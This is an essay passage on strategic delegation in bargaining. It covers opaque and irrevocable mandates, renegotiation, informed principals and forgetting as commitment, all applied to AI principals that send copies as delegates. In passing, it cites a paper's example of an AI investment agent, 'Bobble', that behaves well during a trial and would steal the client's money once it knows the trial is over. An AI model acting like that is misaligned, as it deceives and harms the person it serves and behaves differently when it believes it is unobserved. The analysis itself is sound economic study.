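A software agent could get the same effect by having a program draw the minimum at random and seal the result. The buyer could inspect the code to confirm the odds without seeing the draw. But career concerns don't constrain a program, so the agent would have to make the drawn minimum binding. An agent that can do that can also bind its delegate to a minimum of 60, which secures the same gain of 20 without the gamble, or to a minimum of 90, which secures 50. Opacity is more useful to a principal who can choose an unfamiliar negotiator but can't find or credibly appoint a tough one.

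The seller's advantage shrinks if the buyer also sends an opaque delegate. Suppose the buyer's delegate acts as if the good were worth either 70 or 130, with equal odds. When it acts as if the good were worth 70, it has less to gain from a sale, so it is more willing to gamble on a low offer and plays safe only if *d* is at most 10. If the seller keeps *d* at 20, half the offers will be 60 and half will be 20, and the seller's average gain drops to 5. The seller does better by cutting *d* to 10, because both kinds of buyer's delegate then offer 50 and the seller gains 10.

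Konrad and Thum find many equilibria of this two-sided game, and in nearly all of them both sides use opacity. In a large set, the sale is as likely as it would be without delegates, and the side that receives the offer still gains. Lamprecht and Thum, summarising the earlier paper, add that in these efficient equilibria more opacity on one side goes with less on the other. In a different set, opacity rises on both sides together, and negotiations sometimes fail because the proposer's delegate gambles at one valuation and plays safe at the other.

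In these sales the gain to be divided is fixed, but in Lamprecht and Thum's own model it depends on the agreement. Two parties both benefit from a public good, such as reduced pollution. The party with higher production costs proposes how much each should produce and what it will pay the other. The lower-cost party sends a delegate who attaches a private cost or benefit to every unit. The proposer cannot tell which, so to ensure acceptance it pays enough to satisfy a delegate who attaches a cost. The lower-cost party therefore earns a markup on every unit and always gains from some opacity about its delegate.

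The markup reduces how much the parties produce. Suppose a unit costs 8 to make and the delegate's private cost or benefit is 0.8. The proposer has to treat each unit as if it cost 8.8, so it won't order units worth between 8 and 8.8 to the two parties together, even though both could gain from making them. The proposer's own costs also cap the markup. If the proposer could make each unit itself for 8.5, it would do so rather than pay 8.8, so the producer could safely use a spread of at most 0.5.

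In this version, when both parties send opaque delegates, they always reach an agreement in equilibrium, and their combined welfare is at least as high as when only the producer sends one. It is higher in equilibria where the proposer's opacity leads the producer to choose less opacity, because the markup falls and the parties produce more.

Lamprecht and Thum assume that everyone knows the size of the spread and that neither principal knows which kind of delegate is bargaining. In practice this may be hard to arrange, because a newcomer whose preferences are unknown also has an unknown spread. In the sale above, suppose the delegate's minimum is 20 or 60 but the buyer believes it is 15 or 65. The buyer gambles by offering 15, both kinds of delegate refuse, and a sale worth 60 to the two sides together doesn't happen. Even if everyone knows the spread, the uncertainty may not last, because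 several rounds of bargaining could reveal which kind of delegate the buyer is facing.

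## Will the other side believe limits that the principal could lift?

In the sale where the seller's value was 20 or 50, a floor of 90 worked because the buyer could see it and nobody could change it. Either condition can hold without the other, since a seller can publish instructions that it remains free to rewrite, or give its delegate unchangeable instructions that the buyer never sees.

Schelling illustrates delegation with a small game that shows why both conditions matter. Column chooses I or II, and then Row responds with i or ii. Row can also let a third party choose the response, but the third party's payoffs must come out of Row's own.

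| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| Response i | Row 5, Column 3, third party 2 | Row 0, Column 2, third party 1 |
| Response ii | Row 0, Column 4, third party 1 | Row 1, Column 5, third party 0 |

If Row chooses the response itself, it will answer I with i and II with ii. Column then gets 3 from I and 5 from II, so it chooses II and Row gets 1. The third party prefers i whatever Column does. If the third party chooses the response instead, Column gets 3 from I and 2 from II, so it chooses I. Row receives 5, pays out 2 and keeps 3.

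Now suppose that Column cannot see whether Row has delegated the response. Row is then better off keeping it, whatever Column chooses. If Column chooses I, Row would pick i anyway and save the 2. If Column chooses II, Row would earn 1 instead of losing 1. Row therefore never delegates. Column expects this and chooses II, so Row's payoff is back to 1.

Suppose instead that Column sees the handover but Row can still strike a new bargain with the third party. Column chooses II anyway. The third party is about to pick i, which would leave Row with a loss of 1. Row can offer the third party slightly more than 1 to pick ii. Row gains 1 from ii, so after the payment it roughly breaks even. Row and the third party both prefer this deal, so Column was right to ignore the handover, and Row does worse than if it had never delegated. Schelling therefore requires the assignment to be irrevocable.

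### Mandates that the other side cannot see

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that when all players can send delegates and everyone can see the delegates' contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would help one player without hurting another, and a subgame perfect equilibrium is a stable outcome that does not rest on threats a player would fail to carry out. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (Cai and Cont, 2001) attributes this to "target contracts", which pay a delegate nothing, or even penalise him, unless he achieves a set result. It adds that the theorem assumes contracts that nobody can renegotiate and delegates who cause their principals no trouble. When two sides haggle over a price, every price in the bargaining range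 is Pareto-optimal, so the theorem does not show which side will benefit.

Hidden contracts achieve much less. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that they leave a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, unchanged if everyone knows two things. The first is that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard. The second is that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expects these conditions to fail in most real cases, and a contract written only to motivate the agent or share risk with him may then also commit him in his dealings with others.

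An AI principal that sends a faithful copy of itself probably comes closer to Katz's conditions than a human employer does. The copy has the same goals as the principal and needs no commission to motivate it. A hidden mandate would therefore provide little of the commitment that human contracts create as a side effect in Katz's analysis.

Hidden instructions are weak because the buyer cannot adjust an offer in response to them. Suppose everyone knows that an item is worth 20 to the seller. If the buyer is going to offer 30, a secret floor of 90 only makes the seller miss a gain of 10. If the buyer is going to offer 90, the floor does no harm, but it didn't cause the offer.

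Still, a buyer who expects a floor of 90 will offer 90, so the seller has no reason to set a lower one. This is a Nash equilibrium even without a delegate, but then it rests on an empty threat, because a seller bargaining for itself would accept 80 if the buyer offered it. A delegate under binding orders would refuse 80, so delegation can make the threat credible, provided the buyer expects the floor. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, use this difference to show that hidden contracts can matter more than Katz's result might suggest.

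They also give a reason why the other side might expect it. In their example, a proposer can offer a responder $1 and keep $5, or offer $5 and keep $1. Before the offer, the responder may pay to hire an agent. A tough contract rewards the agent for refusing the low offer and accepting the high one, while a weak contract rewards him for accepting either. The proposer sees whether there is an agent but not which contract the agent has. If the proposer expected the weak contract, he would offer $1, and the responder would have done better to bargain for herself and save the cost of the agent. Hiring an agent therefore makes sense only if she plans to use the tough contract. A proposer who reasons this way offers $5, so the responder gains as long as the agent costs her less than $4 in all.

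In other equilibria, the proposer assumes the agent was hired by mistake and still offers $1. Koçkesen and Ok find these equilibria less plausible because people rarely hire agents by mistake.

This inference is weaker for software. An AI system can start a subagent with very little effort and may do so for reasons unrelated to bargaining, so a counterparty can infer little about a subagent's orders from its presence. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, add that the benefit of unseen delegation depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the situation can recur, and how likely the other side is to observe the delegation. An AI principal that wants buyers to believe its minimum would do better to show them the delegate's mandate. Otherwise, as Cai and Cont observe, the delegate is tempted to tell each buyer that the minimum is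 just below what that buyer would pay, and buyers may stop believing it.

### What a visible floor gains and what it prevents

The 20-or-50 sale made the floor look almost free, because the seller knew that the item was worth 100 to the buyer. Cai and Cont study a seller who does not know the buyer's value and hires a delegate who will find it out and then bargain. The seller announces a minimum price *z* and pays the delegate a commission on whatever he gets above it. The good costs the seller nothing and is worth *s* to the buyer. If the delegate's bargaining skill normally wins him a share *r* of the amount in dispute, the price is

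*z* + *r*(*s* − *z*), provided that *s* is at least *z*.

Suppose *r* is 40% and the good is worth 600 to the buyer. Without a minimum, the price is 240. With a minimum of 375, the two sides bargain over only the remaining 225, and the price is 375 + 0.4 × 225 = 465. But a buyer who values the good at 350 would have paid 140 without the minimum, and with it there is no sale.

Cai and Cont calculate the best minimum price when the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 950. It ranges from 365 to 390 and is lower for more able delegates, which gives them more discretion. The seller's average gain rises from 169.6 to 281.33, while the buyer's falls from 256 to 115. About 39% of the time there is no sale, which loses roughly 16% of the possible gains from trade.

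If the delegate has no discretion above the floor, the floor is a fixed price. Cai and Cont's formula gives 475 as the best fixed price in this example, and it would earn the seller about 240 on average. The delegate earns the seller more than that, even after his pay, because he charges keen buyers more and can still sell to some who would not pay 475.

The seller is tempted to lower the minimum whenever the buyer values the good at slightly less than that, because both sides would gain from a sale that is otherwise lost. Cai and Cont warn that if the seller can lower the minimum in these cases, there is no strong reason why the seller could not do so in any others. A buyer who values the good at 600 could pretend to value it at 350, and a seller who cannot tell the difference would lower the minimum for him too.

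They suggest that American car dealers have found a way to resist. Car salesmen typically earn a commission on the amount above a car's invoice price, so they are unwilling to sell for less. The dealer's real cost is lower than the invoice price, partly because the manufacturer pays back 2% to 3% of it once the car sells. The invoice price works as a minimum, and the manufacturer's involvement helps keep it credible. Reputation can also keep a minimum credible for a seller with many customers. A seller who drops a minimum of 90 on an item worth 20 to them may save one sale, but they risk losing a gain of 70 on each later sale to a buyer who hears about it.

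### Rewriting the mandate after a refusal

Without such outside help, a visible contract may give the principal no advantage. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008) explain why in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*. Suppose the contract can cover everything that might happen, and the principal and delegate can rewrite it at any moment without cost. If the delegate is about to refuse an offer that the principal would like to accept, they can change the contract and share the gain. The other side knows this, so even after seeing the original contract, it makes the same offer it would have made to the principal.

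Gerratana and Koçkesen find an exception when the principal cannot see what the other side has offered. In their example, the offer gives the delegate's side either 1 or 2. If the agent accepts, he collects that amount but owes the principal 2, and if he refuses, he owes her 0.5. He would lose 1 by accepting the low offer and only 0.5 by refusing it, so he refuses. Both he and the principal would be better off if she let him accept and pay her, say, 0.75 instead. But she cannot tell whether the offer was in fact the high one and the agent is trying to keep some of her money, so she rejects any payment below 2. The other side can foresee this, so it makes the high offer.

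The commitment holds here because the principal doesn't know what the other side offered and the agent has a motive to lie to her about it. Neither condition might hold with an AI delegate. A faithful copy of the principal has no reason to hide a good offer, and the principal may be able to read the whole exchange with the counterparty. An AI principal could therefore believe a report of a low offer and lift the limit, which makes a trustworthy delegate a worse commitment device than a mildly dishonest one.

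Even a self-interested agent does not always protect the commitment. In a second game that Gerratana and Koçkesen analyse, the agent can promise the principal a larger payment than she expects under the old contract, whatever the other side has done, so she accepts without needing to know what that was.

The $5,000 bet in the house sale failed in a different way, because the seller could renegotiate its terms with the third party. Schelling argues that such a contract mostly moves the negotiation to another person. It binds the buyer only to the extent that this person is hard to reach or has little reason to concede. Bets with many people would bind him more tightly, because the seller would have to bring them all into the negotiation. Schelling also imagines institutions that specialise in buying such contractual claims and that need a reputation for never renegotiating to succeed. An AI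 principal could similarly give an outside firm sole control over changes to the mandate. The counterparty would then need to judge the firm's incentives as well as the principal's.

### Waiting for the parent

A surviving parent, meaning an AI principal that keeps running after it has sent a delegate, can lift the delegate's floor by messaging it, overruling it, or shutting it down and sending another. If messages are blocked, the parent can still overrule or replace the delegate. Even if nobody can alter or stop the delegate, the parent can avoid the floor if it can sell without going through the delegate. For the floor to be believable, the parent must therefore also give up control of whatever it is selling.

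The buyer does not have to persuade the delegate of anything. It can refuse to pay 90 and wait for the parent to step in. Suppose both sides know that the item is worth 20 to the parent and 100 to the buyer. Paying a floor *f* now gains the buyer 100 − *f*. If the buyer refuses and the parent takes over, the buyer can offer 20 and gain 80. Let *w* be the chance that this happens, multiplied by the fraction of the gain that remains after the delay. The buyer pays the floor only if

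100 − *f* ≥ 80*w*, that is, if *f* ≤ 100 − 80*w*.

| Value of *w* | Highest floor the buyer will pay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 90% | 28 |
| 50% | 60 |
| 12.5% | 90 |
| 0% | 100 |

A floor of 90 therefore holds only if *w* is at most 12.5%. A human board that cannot meet for months imposes a long delay on the buyer. A software parent may answer within seconds, which would make *w* close to the chance that it would relent. The parent has a strong reason to relent once the delegate has failed, because selling at 21 is better than not selling. Waiting also removes the effect of the delegate's ignorance, since the buyer ends up bargaining with the parent, which knows its own reservation value.

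These figures assume that a buyer that refuses the floor cannot come back and pay it later. If it can, refusing only delays the trade. Suppose the delay reduces the buyer's gain by 1% and there is a 1% chance that the parent will relent. Paying 90 immediately gains the buyer 10. Waiting gains it 0.99 × (0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 10), or about 10.6, so it waits. A floor backed by a surviving parent therefore needs a deadline after which the parent cannot reopen talks and no trade is possible.

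Bester and Sákovics (2001), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, are more optimistic about renegotiable mandates. In their model, an intermediary can break off talks with a buyer to renegotiate his contract with the seller. This takes time, which preserves part of the commitment, and the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough, even though patient buyers lose little by waiting. One difference from the arithmetic above is that their intermediary breaks off the talks, whereas the buyer in the arithmetic can force the parent to act by refusing. An extension of the model shows that the gains shrink in markets where traders can search for partners more efficiently.

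*Delegated Bargaining* (Kosterina, 2021) models a negotiation in which an opponent makes all the offers and a principal decides in each period whether to let an agent negotiate or to take over. The agent is the opposite of an uninformed delegate, because he knows what an agreement would cost to carry out and the principal does not. The model still shows how the power to take over affects a negotiation.

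For example, suppose that an agreement produces a benefit of 1, that the agent's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.8, and that the principal's cost is always 0.1 higher than the agent's. If the principal negotiates, the opponent offers 0.5, which is her average cost, and she gains nothing on average. If she could commit to leaving the agent in charge permanently, the opponent would offer 0.8 at once, because the agent would refuse any lower offer, knowing that a better one would follow moments later. The principal would then gain an average of 0.3.

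She cannot get this much if she remains free to take over. Suppose the agent has refused offers that he would have accepted if his cost were below 0.6. His cost must then be between 0.6 and 0.8, so hers averages 0.8, and even an offer of 0.8 would gain her nothing. She will therefore take over if he refuses again. The opponent can foresee this, so it stops raising its offers to the agent before they reach 0.8 and deals with the principal instead. Because she would take over at that stage, the opponent offers less earlier, and its highest offer to the agent can be well below 0.8.

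Some versions of Kosterina's model also have equilibria with long delays. In these, the opponent does equally well whether it makes the agent an acceptable offer or waits for the principal to intervene. Having an agent benefits the principal only at the start of the talks, and the principal gains nothing from prolonging them.

### Successors and ratification

If a successor has replaced its parent, the parent has permanently stopped, and nobody else can change the floor, then the buyer has nobody to wait for and *w* in the arithmetic above falls to zero. The buyer would need evidence both that the parent has permanently stopped and that nobody else can change the floor. Watching one copy of the parent shut down does not prove that no backup could return and reclaim the goods.

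Removing the parent makes the limit binding only if the successor cannot revise it. A successor that shares its parent's aims and can revise its own instructions is the new principal, and the buyer can bargain with it as it would with the old one. If the successor never learned the reservation value, it will rely on an estimate, as the uninformed delegate that accepted 35 did.

Some delegates can make a deal only if the parent ratifies it, and the effect depends on the parent's powers. If the parent can only approve or veto the deals that the delegate brings back, it cannot accept an offer that the delegate has refused, so a floor of 90 still holds. If the parent can also amend the delegate's terms or invite a new offer, the buyer can hold out for the parent and has a formal procedure for reaching it.

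A veto makes a side tougher only when its holder is harder to satisfy than the delegate. A parent whose reservation value is 20 would approve any price above 20, so its veto alone gives the buyer no reason to offer more. Haller and Holden, whose work Cai and Cont summarise, show how a divided group can do better by requiring a supermajority to ratify. Suppose five owners have minimum prices of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70. A simple majority would approve a price of 40, but a rule requiring four votes raises the necessary price to 60. A buyer who values the item at 100 will pay that. If the buyer values it at only 50, the stricter rule blocks a sale that three of the five owners wanted.

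## Can the other side, or the delegate itself, work out what was withheld?

A principal can leave its reservation value out of the mandate and still reveal it through the floor, which usually depends on that value. This problem didn't arise in the 20-or-50 sale because the seller knew the good was worth 100 to the buyer, so its best floor was close to 100 whatever the good was worth to the seller. If the seller is unsure what the buyer would pay, a higher floor risks losing the sale, and how much risk is worth taking depends on the seller's own value.

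### What a floor gives away

Suppose the good's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only the buyer knows it. The seller sets a visible, irrevocable floor *f*. The buyer pays exactly *f* if the good is worth at least that much to it, which happens with probability (100 − *f*)/100. A seller whose own value is *r* therefore expects to gain

(*f* − *r*) × (100 − *f*)/100.

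The seller's best floor *f* is halfway between its value *r* and 100, at (100 + *r*)/2. The best floor is 60 if the seller's value is 20, and 75 if it is 50. Anyone who knows this rule can calculate *r* from *f*, since *r* = 2*f* − 100. A buyer or delegate who reads "60" in the mandate can therefore work out the value of 20 that the seller left out.

The seller can avoid this by fixing the floor before it learns its own value. It then bases the floor on the average value, 35, and chooses 67.5, which reveals nothing about its actual value.

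| Floor | Gain if the seller's value is 20 | Gain if it is 50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 or 75, depending on the value | 16.00 | 6.25 | 11.13 |
| 67.5 in both cases | 15.44 | 5.69 | 10.56 |

Hiding the value reduces the seller's gain by about 5%, and the seller gets nothing in return if the floor holds, because a buyer who has worked out that the seller's value is 20 must still pay 60 or go without.

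The disclosure matters if the floor can be lifted. In the extreme case, the buyer can always bypass the delegate and make its one offer to the seller. A buyer who has inferred the seller's value offers exactly that, and the seller gains nothing. If the floor is 67.5 whether the seller's value is 20 or 50, the buyer has the same choice as in the 20-or-50 sale, between a safe offer of 50 and a gamble on 20. It prefers to offer 50 only if the good is worth at least 80 to it, which is true of one buyer in five. A seller whose value is 20 therefore gains 30 a fifth of the time, an average gain of 3 across both kinds of seller.

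Hiding the value loses the seller 0.56 if the floor is sure to hold, but gains it 3 if the floor is sure to fail. If the buyer learns whether the floor will hold before making an offer, a seller choosing its policy in advance should prefer the uninformative floor once the chance of failure exceeds about 16%.

A seller that already knows its value may also be tempted to imitate a seller with a higher one. Suppose buyers take a floor of 75 as a sign that the seller's value is 50. A seller whose value is 20 could also set 75, and if the floor failed, every buyer who valued the good at 50 or more would offer 50. This imitation is worthwhile once the chance of failure exceeds about 13%, and buyers then can't reliably infer the seller's value from a floor of 75. If the floor were irrevocable, the low-value seller would have no reason to imitate, because setting 75 would earn it 13.75 instead of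 16.

Imitation can greatly reduce trade when a seller is free to keep cutting its price. In *Durable Goods Monopoly with Incomplete Information*, Ausubel and Deneckere study a seller whose cost is private and show that if the seller with the lowest cost opens with a price close to that cost, the overall chance of any trade must shrink towards zero. They also find other equilibria in which trade goes comparatively well.

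### When every principal would write the same mandate

Economists call this the informed-principal problem. In *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, Myerson (1983) explains that a principal who wants to conceal information must choose the same rules whatever the information is, even though it may affect which rules the principal prefers. Myerson's theory is about "inscrutable" choices, which reveal none of the principal's information.

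A principal can always make its proposal inscrutable. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) explain in *Neo-Optimum* that any menu of rules can become a single "grand" set of rules that lets the principal pick from the menu later. For example, both kinds of seller could publish the same mandate, saying that a sealed envelope contains a floor of either 60 or 75. But the buyer learns the seller's value when the envelope opens, so this helps only if the buyer has committed to something by then.

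Whether hiding a fact helps depends on whom it affects. In the floor example, the seller's value affects only the seller, a case called private values. Mylovanov and Tröger (2013), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, show that in this case a seller who owns the whole good, cares only about money and can commit to terms will post the same prices as if everybody knew her value, so she gains nothing by keeping it private.

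That changes if each side owns part of the good, like partners splitting up a business. The partner who proposes the terms may end up buying or selling, and the other doesn't know which. Mylovanov and Tröger find that the proposer almost always does better in this case if her value is private. Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, find that privacy generally helps a principal even with private values, but they focus mainly on people who dislike risk. In their model too, the advantage disappears if everyone is risk-neutral.

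*The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II* (Maskin and Tirole, 1992) studies common values, where the hidden fact also matters to the other side. Disclosure can then affect the outcome even if nobody can raise the floor. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be bad or good. A bad car is worth 20 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, and a good one is worth 50 to the seller and 100 to the buyer. Only the seller knows which it is.

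If both kinds of seller set an irrevocable floor of 80, the buyer learns nothing and pays 80, the car's average value to the buyer. The seller gains 60 on a bad car and 30 on a good one, an average of 45. But the owner of a good car could set herself apart by offering to sell at 99 with only a 70% chance that the sale goes ahead. This would earn her 0.7 × 49 = 34.3, which is more than 30, while the owner of a bad car would earn 0.7 × 79 = 55.3, which is less than 60. A buyer who sees the offer can therefore conclude that the car is good.

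If the sellers do separate, the owner of a bad car sells at 60 and gains 40. The owner of a good car asks for 100 and sells only half the time, because if she sold more often, the owner of a bad car would also ask for 100. She gains 25 on average, so the average gain across both sellers is 32.5. Both kinds of seller would prefer the shared price.

Economists disagree about which outcome to expect. Nishimura (2019), in *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading*, applies a test called the intuitive criterion, which rejects an outcome if some kind of seller could convincingly set herself apart, as the owner of the good car did. Only the equilibrium that is worst for the seller passes this test. Mylovanov and Tröger's more recent solution allows the shared terms in a similar hiring example, provided the high-quality type prefers them.

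A seller can avoid this problem by setting the floor of 80 before inspecting the car, since the buyer then has nothing to infer from the floor. This benefit depends on the seller's ignorance, not the delegate's. If the seller sets the floor after inspecting the car, it can reveal what the seller learned, however little the delegate knows.

The shared price of 80 also depends on the buyer being unable to back out, for example by returning a bad car. *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining* (Leventoğlu, 2022) makes a similar point about two states in dispute. One state sets the terms and privately knows the other's chance of winning a war. Suppose that chance is either 60% or 40%, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. In the separating outcome, the informed state offers half the prize when its opponent is strong. When its opponent is weak, it offers 30%,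 which leads to war half the time. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the uninformed side must keep to the agreed terms even after it learns the truth, which can allow better deals. Leventoğlu objects that nobody can hold a state to a settlement that is worse for it than fighting.

### When the buyer tells the delegate

A buyer who has worked out the seller's value can tell the delegate. The buyer might explain that a floor of 60 implies a value of 20, so selling at 30 would leave the principal better off than no sale. A convinced delegate must still refuse if the floor is irrevocable, but it will accept if it may depart from its instructions when that would help its principal.

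The delegate learns less from an unsupported claim than from this calculation. In the 20-or-50 sale, a buyer facing an uninformed delegate with no floor wants it to believe that the value is 20 in either case, so the delegate has no reason to believe what the buyer says. Suppose instead that the buyer has a document proving the seller's value, and the delegate knows the buyer has it. If the value is 20, the buyer produces the document and offers 20. If it is 50, the buyer would rather say nothing and offer 35, but the delegate can infer that a buyer with proof of the lower value would have shown it. The delegate therefore refuses 35, and the buyer has to offer 50.

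Economists call this the unravelling argument. The delegate learns the value even though no one on its own side told it, and the buyer keeps the whole gain, as it did when it could read the seller's value directly. A delegate that doesn't know whether the buyer has proof can infer less from silence.

Information from the other side does the most harm where ignorance had been helping without a floor. In Roesler and Szentes's example, a partly informed buyer paid 0.204 for an object worth between 0 and 1, and gained 0.296 on average. In *Buyer-Optimal Robust Information Structures*, Terstiege and Wasser (2018) let the seller add to what the buyer knows. He can do this without knowing her value, for example by offering her a longer trial period. He can earn 0.25 by letting her learn her exact value, so he will not settle for 0.204, and she can gain at most 0.25.

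She can still get that much if she chooses carefully what not to learn. In Terstiege and Wasser's solution, she learns the exact value if it is above ½. If it is below ½, she learns only how far it is from ¼. For instance, if she learns that the distance is 0.1, she knows the object is worth either 0.15 or 0.35, so her estimate is ¼. The seller charges ¼ and always sells.

If she learned only that the value is below ½, her estimate would also be ¼, but the seller could profit by giving her more information. He would let her find out whether the value is above ¼, charge ⅜, sell three-quarters of the time and earn 0.28. If she already knows the value's distance from ¼, nothing he can add raises his earnings above 0.25. A principal that relies on a partly informed delegate therefore has to consider both how much the delegate knows and which gaps the counterparty would profit from filling.

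The principal could instead restrict what the delegate can receive. Schelling advises soldiers facing a riot to catch no one's eye and show no sign that messages are getting through. He also observes that evidence needs a suitable channel, since you can show that a cheque is signed by posting it but not by telephone. A delegate whose only input is a price can receive offers but not examine documents. It will also miss news that its principal would have wanted it to act on, such as proof that the goods have been damaged.

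### When the delegate asks why it lacks the number

Schelling remarks that it can be rational to choose an irrational agent. A delegate that wrongly believes the good is worth 90 to its principal will sincerely turn down an offer of 60, even if it is free to accept. If the delegate were certain to keep that belief, the seller would not need to make the price floor irrevocable.

Even modest doubt weakens such a delegate. Suppose it thinks its principal's value really is 90 with probability *b*, and is otherwise equally likely to be 20 or 50. Its estimate of the value is then 35 + 55*b*, so it will accept 62.5 if *b* is one half, and 60 if *b* is below about 45%.

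A capable delegate has good reason to doubt that the good is worth 90 to its principal. If it were, the principal could have said so and would have had little reason to remove anything from the delegate's memory. The missing memory therefore suggests that the floor is above the true value. A copy of the principal is especially well placed to draw this conclusion, because it can ask itself what floor it would have set if the value were 20 or 50 and compare the answers with its instructions.

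The delegate could learn from the buyer what was withheld. To make the floor credible, the principal let the buyer inspect how it built the delegate, so the buyer may know exactly what the principal removed. If that information might change the delegate's mind, the buyer has every reason to share it. Hiding the construction from the buyer better protects the delegate's mistaken belief, but it also gives the buyer less reason to believe that the delegate will be firm.

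In some other situations, an agent's ignorance helps it even though it is fully aware of that ignorance. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes an artificial agent, Bobble, that offers to invest Alice's money after a free trial. If Bobble remembers whether the trial is over, it behaves well during the trial and then steals the money. Alice foresees this and declines the offer. If Bobble can't remember, cheating is too risky because it might still be in the trial and get caught, so it cooperates throughout and both of them do better.

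Bobble has no false belief that anyone could correct, and cooperating is its best choice given what it doesn't know. The delegate that was free to go below its floor of 90, by contrast, knew enough to give in.

### Forgetting and never knowing

In a discussion of mediators, Schelling writes that "no player can persuasively commit himself to forget something." A mediator can compare two secret offers and announce only whether they are compatible. The players need a mediator because neither could convincingly promise to disregard what the other revealed.

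Schlegel and Sun (2025) argue in *Conditional Recall* that artificial agents may escape this limit. They point to secure hardware that lets outsiders verify which program is running and confirm that it deletes its secrets afterwards. However, researchers have found ways to extract information from such hardware.

One of their examples, which they credit to Wei Dai, shows how a seller could gain by credibly forgetting. A shopkeeper meets the same customer on two days. The customer's value for the product is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shopkeeper who remembers the first day charges 0.3, then 0.6 on the second day if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. The customer anticipates the increase, so he buys on the first day only if his value is at least 0.6. The shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average over the two days. A shopkeeper who is known to forget charges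 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average, because the customer no longer has a reason to refuse a price below his value.

In another example, a buyer haggling over a rug visibly takes a drug that makes him forget how long he has been haggling. He keeps offering $4,000, and the vendor, who had asked for $10,000, gives in because waiting will not make the buyer raise his offer. The buyer forgets the course of the haggling but still knows that he would pay up to $12,000, whereas an uninformed delegate doesn't know its principal's limit. This outcome is also only one equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun construct. A buyer whose beliefs never change will behave the same way at every moment, but that alone doesn't rule out his giving in.

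An agent that knows its reservation value and sends out a copy without it has not forgotten the value in this sense. The original still knows it, and the buyer may try to reach the original. Even if the original also deletes the value, the mandate still contains a floor of 60 that the original chose while it knew the value, and either the original or the copy can work back from that floor to the value of 20.

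An agent that has never learned its value leaves no such trace. It can set a floor of 67.5 and show the buyer its whole memory without deleting anything first. It gives up 0.56 on average by choosing the floor without knowing its value. It must still be unable to look up the value later and lower the floor.

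## Is sending such a delegate any different from binding oneself?

In a September 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, *Principals, agents, negotiation, and precommitments*, a user called gwillen compares two pizza places that have run out of pepperoni and have only meat-lover's slices left. At a family-owned place, a customer can offer the pepperoni price for the more expensive slice, and the owner will probably accept. At a chain, the cashier has no authority to agree, so a hungry customer pays the menu price. According to gwillen, a sign saying all prices are final might annoy people, but nobody minds a cashier who cannot haggle.

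One commenter did not see why the cashier should matter. If the restaurant gains by being unable to haggle, the commenter argued, it could rewrite its own source code to remove the option, or simply refuse, and a customer would have no reason to react differently to a delegate. A later reply calls this "Eliezer's point", presumably meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and devised timeless decision theory. The comment relies on a finished version of that theory with "reflective consistency", meaning that an agent following it would never wish it had a different decision procedure. Such an agent would have no use for a delegate whose only advantage is having fewer choices.

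Another commenter replied that changing your own source code helps only if other people believe you did it. For any program that passes every test, displays harmless code and then behaves as promised, there is another that passes the same tests and displays the same code but does something else. The same worry applies to electronic voting machines. The commenter added that people more readily believe a cashier won't exceed his authority than that an owner will turn down a profitable sale, even if the owner swears he decided long ago never to haggle.

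Other replies hold that people forgive a delegate's limits more readily than limits a negotiator puts on himself. If someone rewrites his own code to be selfish and then blames the code, people are likely to ask why he rewrote it. They seldom ask an employee to justify the company rules he follows. Customers also can't easily tell which of a cashier's limits the company needed anyway, perhaps to prevent theft, and which it imposed to get a better price.

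These explain well why the tactic works on pizza customers, but they apply unevenly to software. The doubt about published code applies equally to a delegate's code and its principal's. The cashier is believable partly because he could lose his job, a threat that doesn't apply to a faithful copy of the owner. A principal that lets the counterparty inspect how it built the delegate can't pretend the limit is accidental.

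### The same rule gets the same offer

Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when the counterparty sees everything. Here is how the argument applies to a sale in which the buyer makes the only offer.

1. An acceptance rule says, for each offer and each thing the negotiator might know, whether the negotiator accepts.
2. A buyer who can read the rule, and whatever information the rule uses, knows how the negotiator would answer every offer.
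3. The buyer's gain depends only on the price and on whether the sale happens, so the buyer chooses the offer that does best against the rule.
4. If a seller and a delegate run the same rule on the same information, they get the same offer.

In the sale with a floor of 90, the buyer's reason for offering 90 does not depend on whether the other party owns the item, so a seller that binds itself to refuse anything below 90 gets 90, just as its delegate would.

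The argument also applies to some cases in which ignorance helped without any floor. In Roesler and Szentes's example, a buyer who learned only whether an object's value was above 0.618 faced a price of 0.309. A buyer who knows the exact value could bind herself to act as if she knew only that much, paying up to 0.309 whenever the value is below 0.618 and up to 0.809 otherwise. A seller who knows this rule but not the value expects the same sales at each price as before, and so still charges 0.309. The informed buyer has to be bound because she would otherwise refuse to pay 0.309 for an object she knows is worth 0.1, while the ignorant buyer would pay it without being bound.

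An informed agent can follow any rule that an uninformed one can, by disregarding what it knows, and it can also follow rules that depend on that knowledge. So if an agent can bind itself to any rule and prove that it has done so, sending an uninformed delegate gives it no new options. Such a delegate is useful to an agent that can't do this, because the desired behaviour can be the best choice for a delegate that doesn't know the agent's limits.

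### Delegates as commitment devices

Game theorists have formalized the same idea. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) defines a commitment device as anything that selects a player's strategy in response to the device the other player has chosen. A delegate with irreversible instructions is one such device, and so is a shop's advertisement promising to sell televisions for $500 and match any competitor's price.

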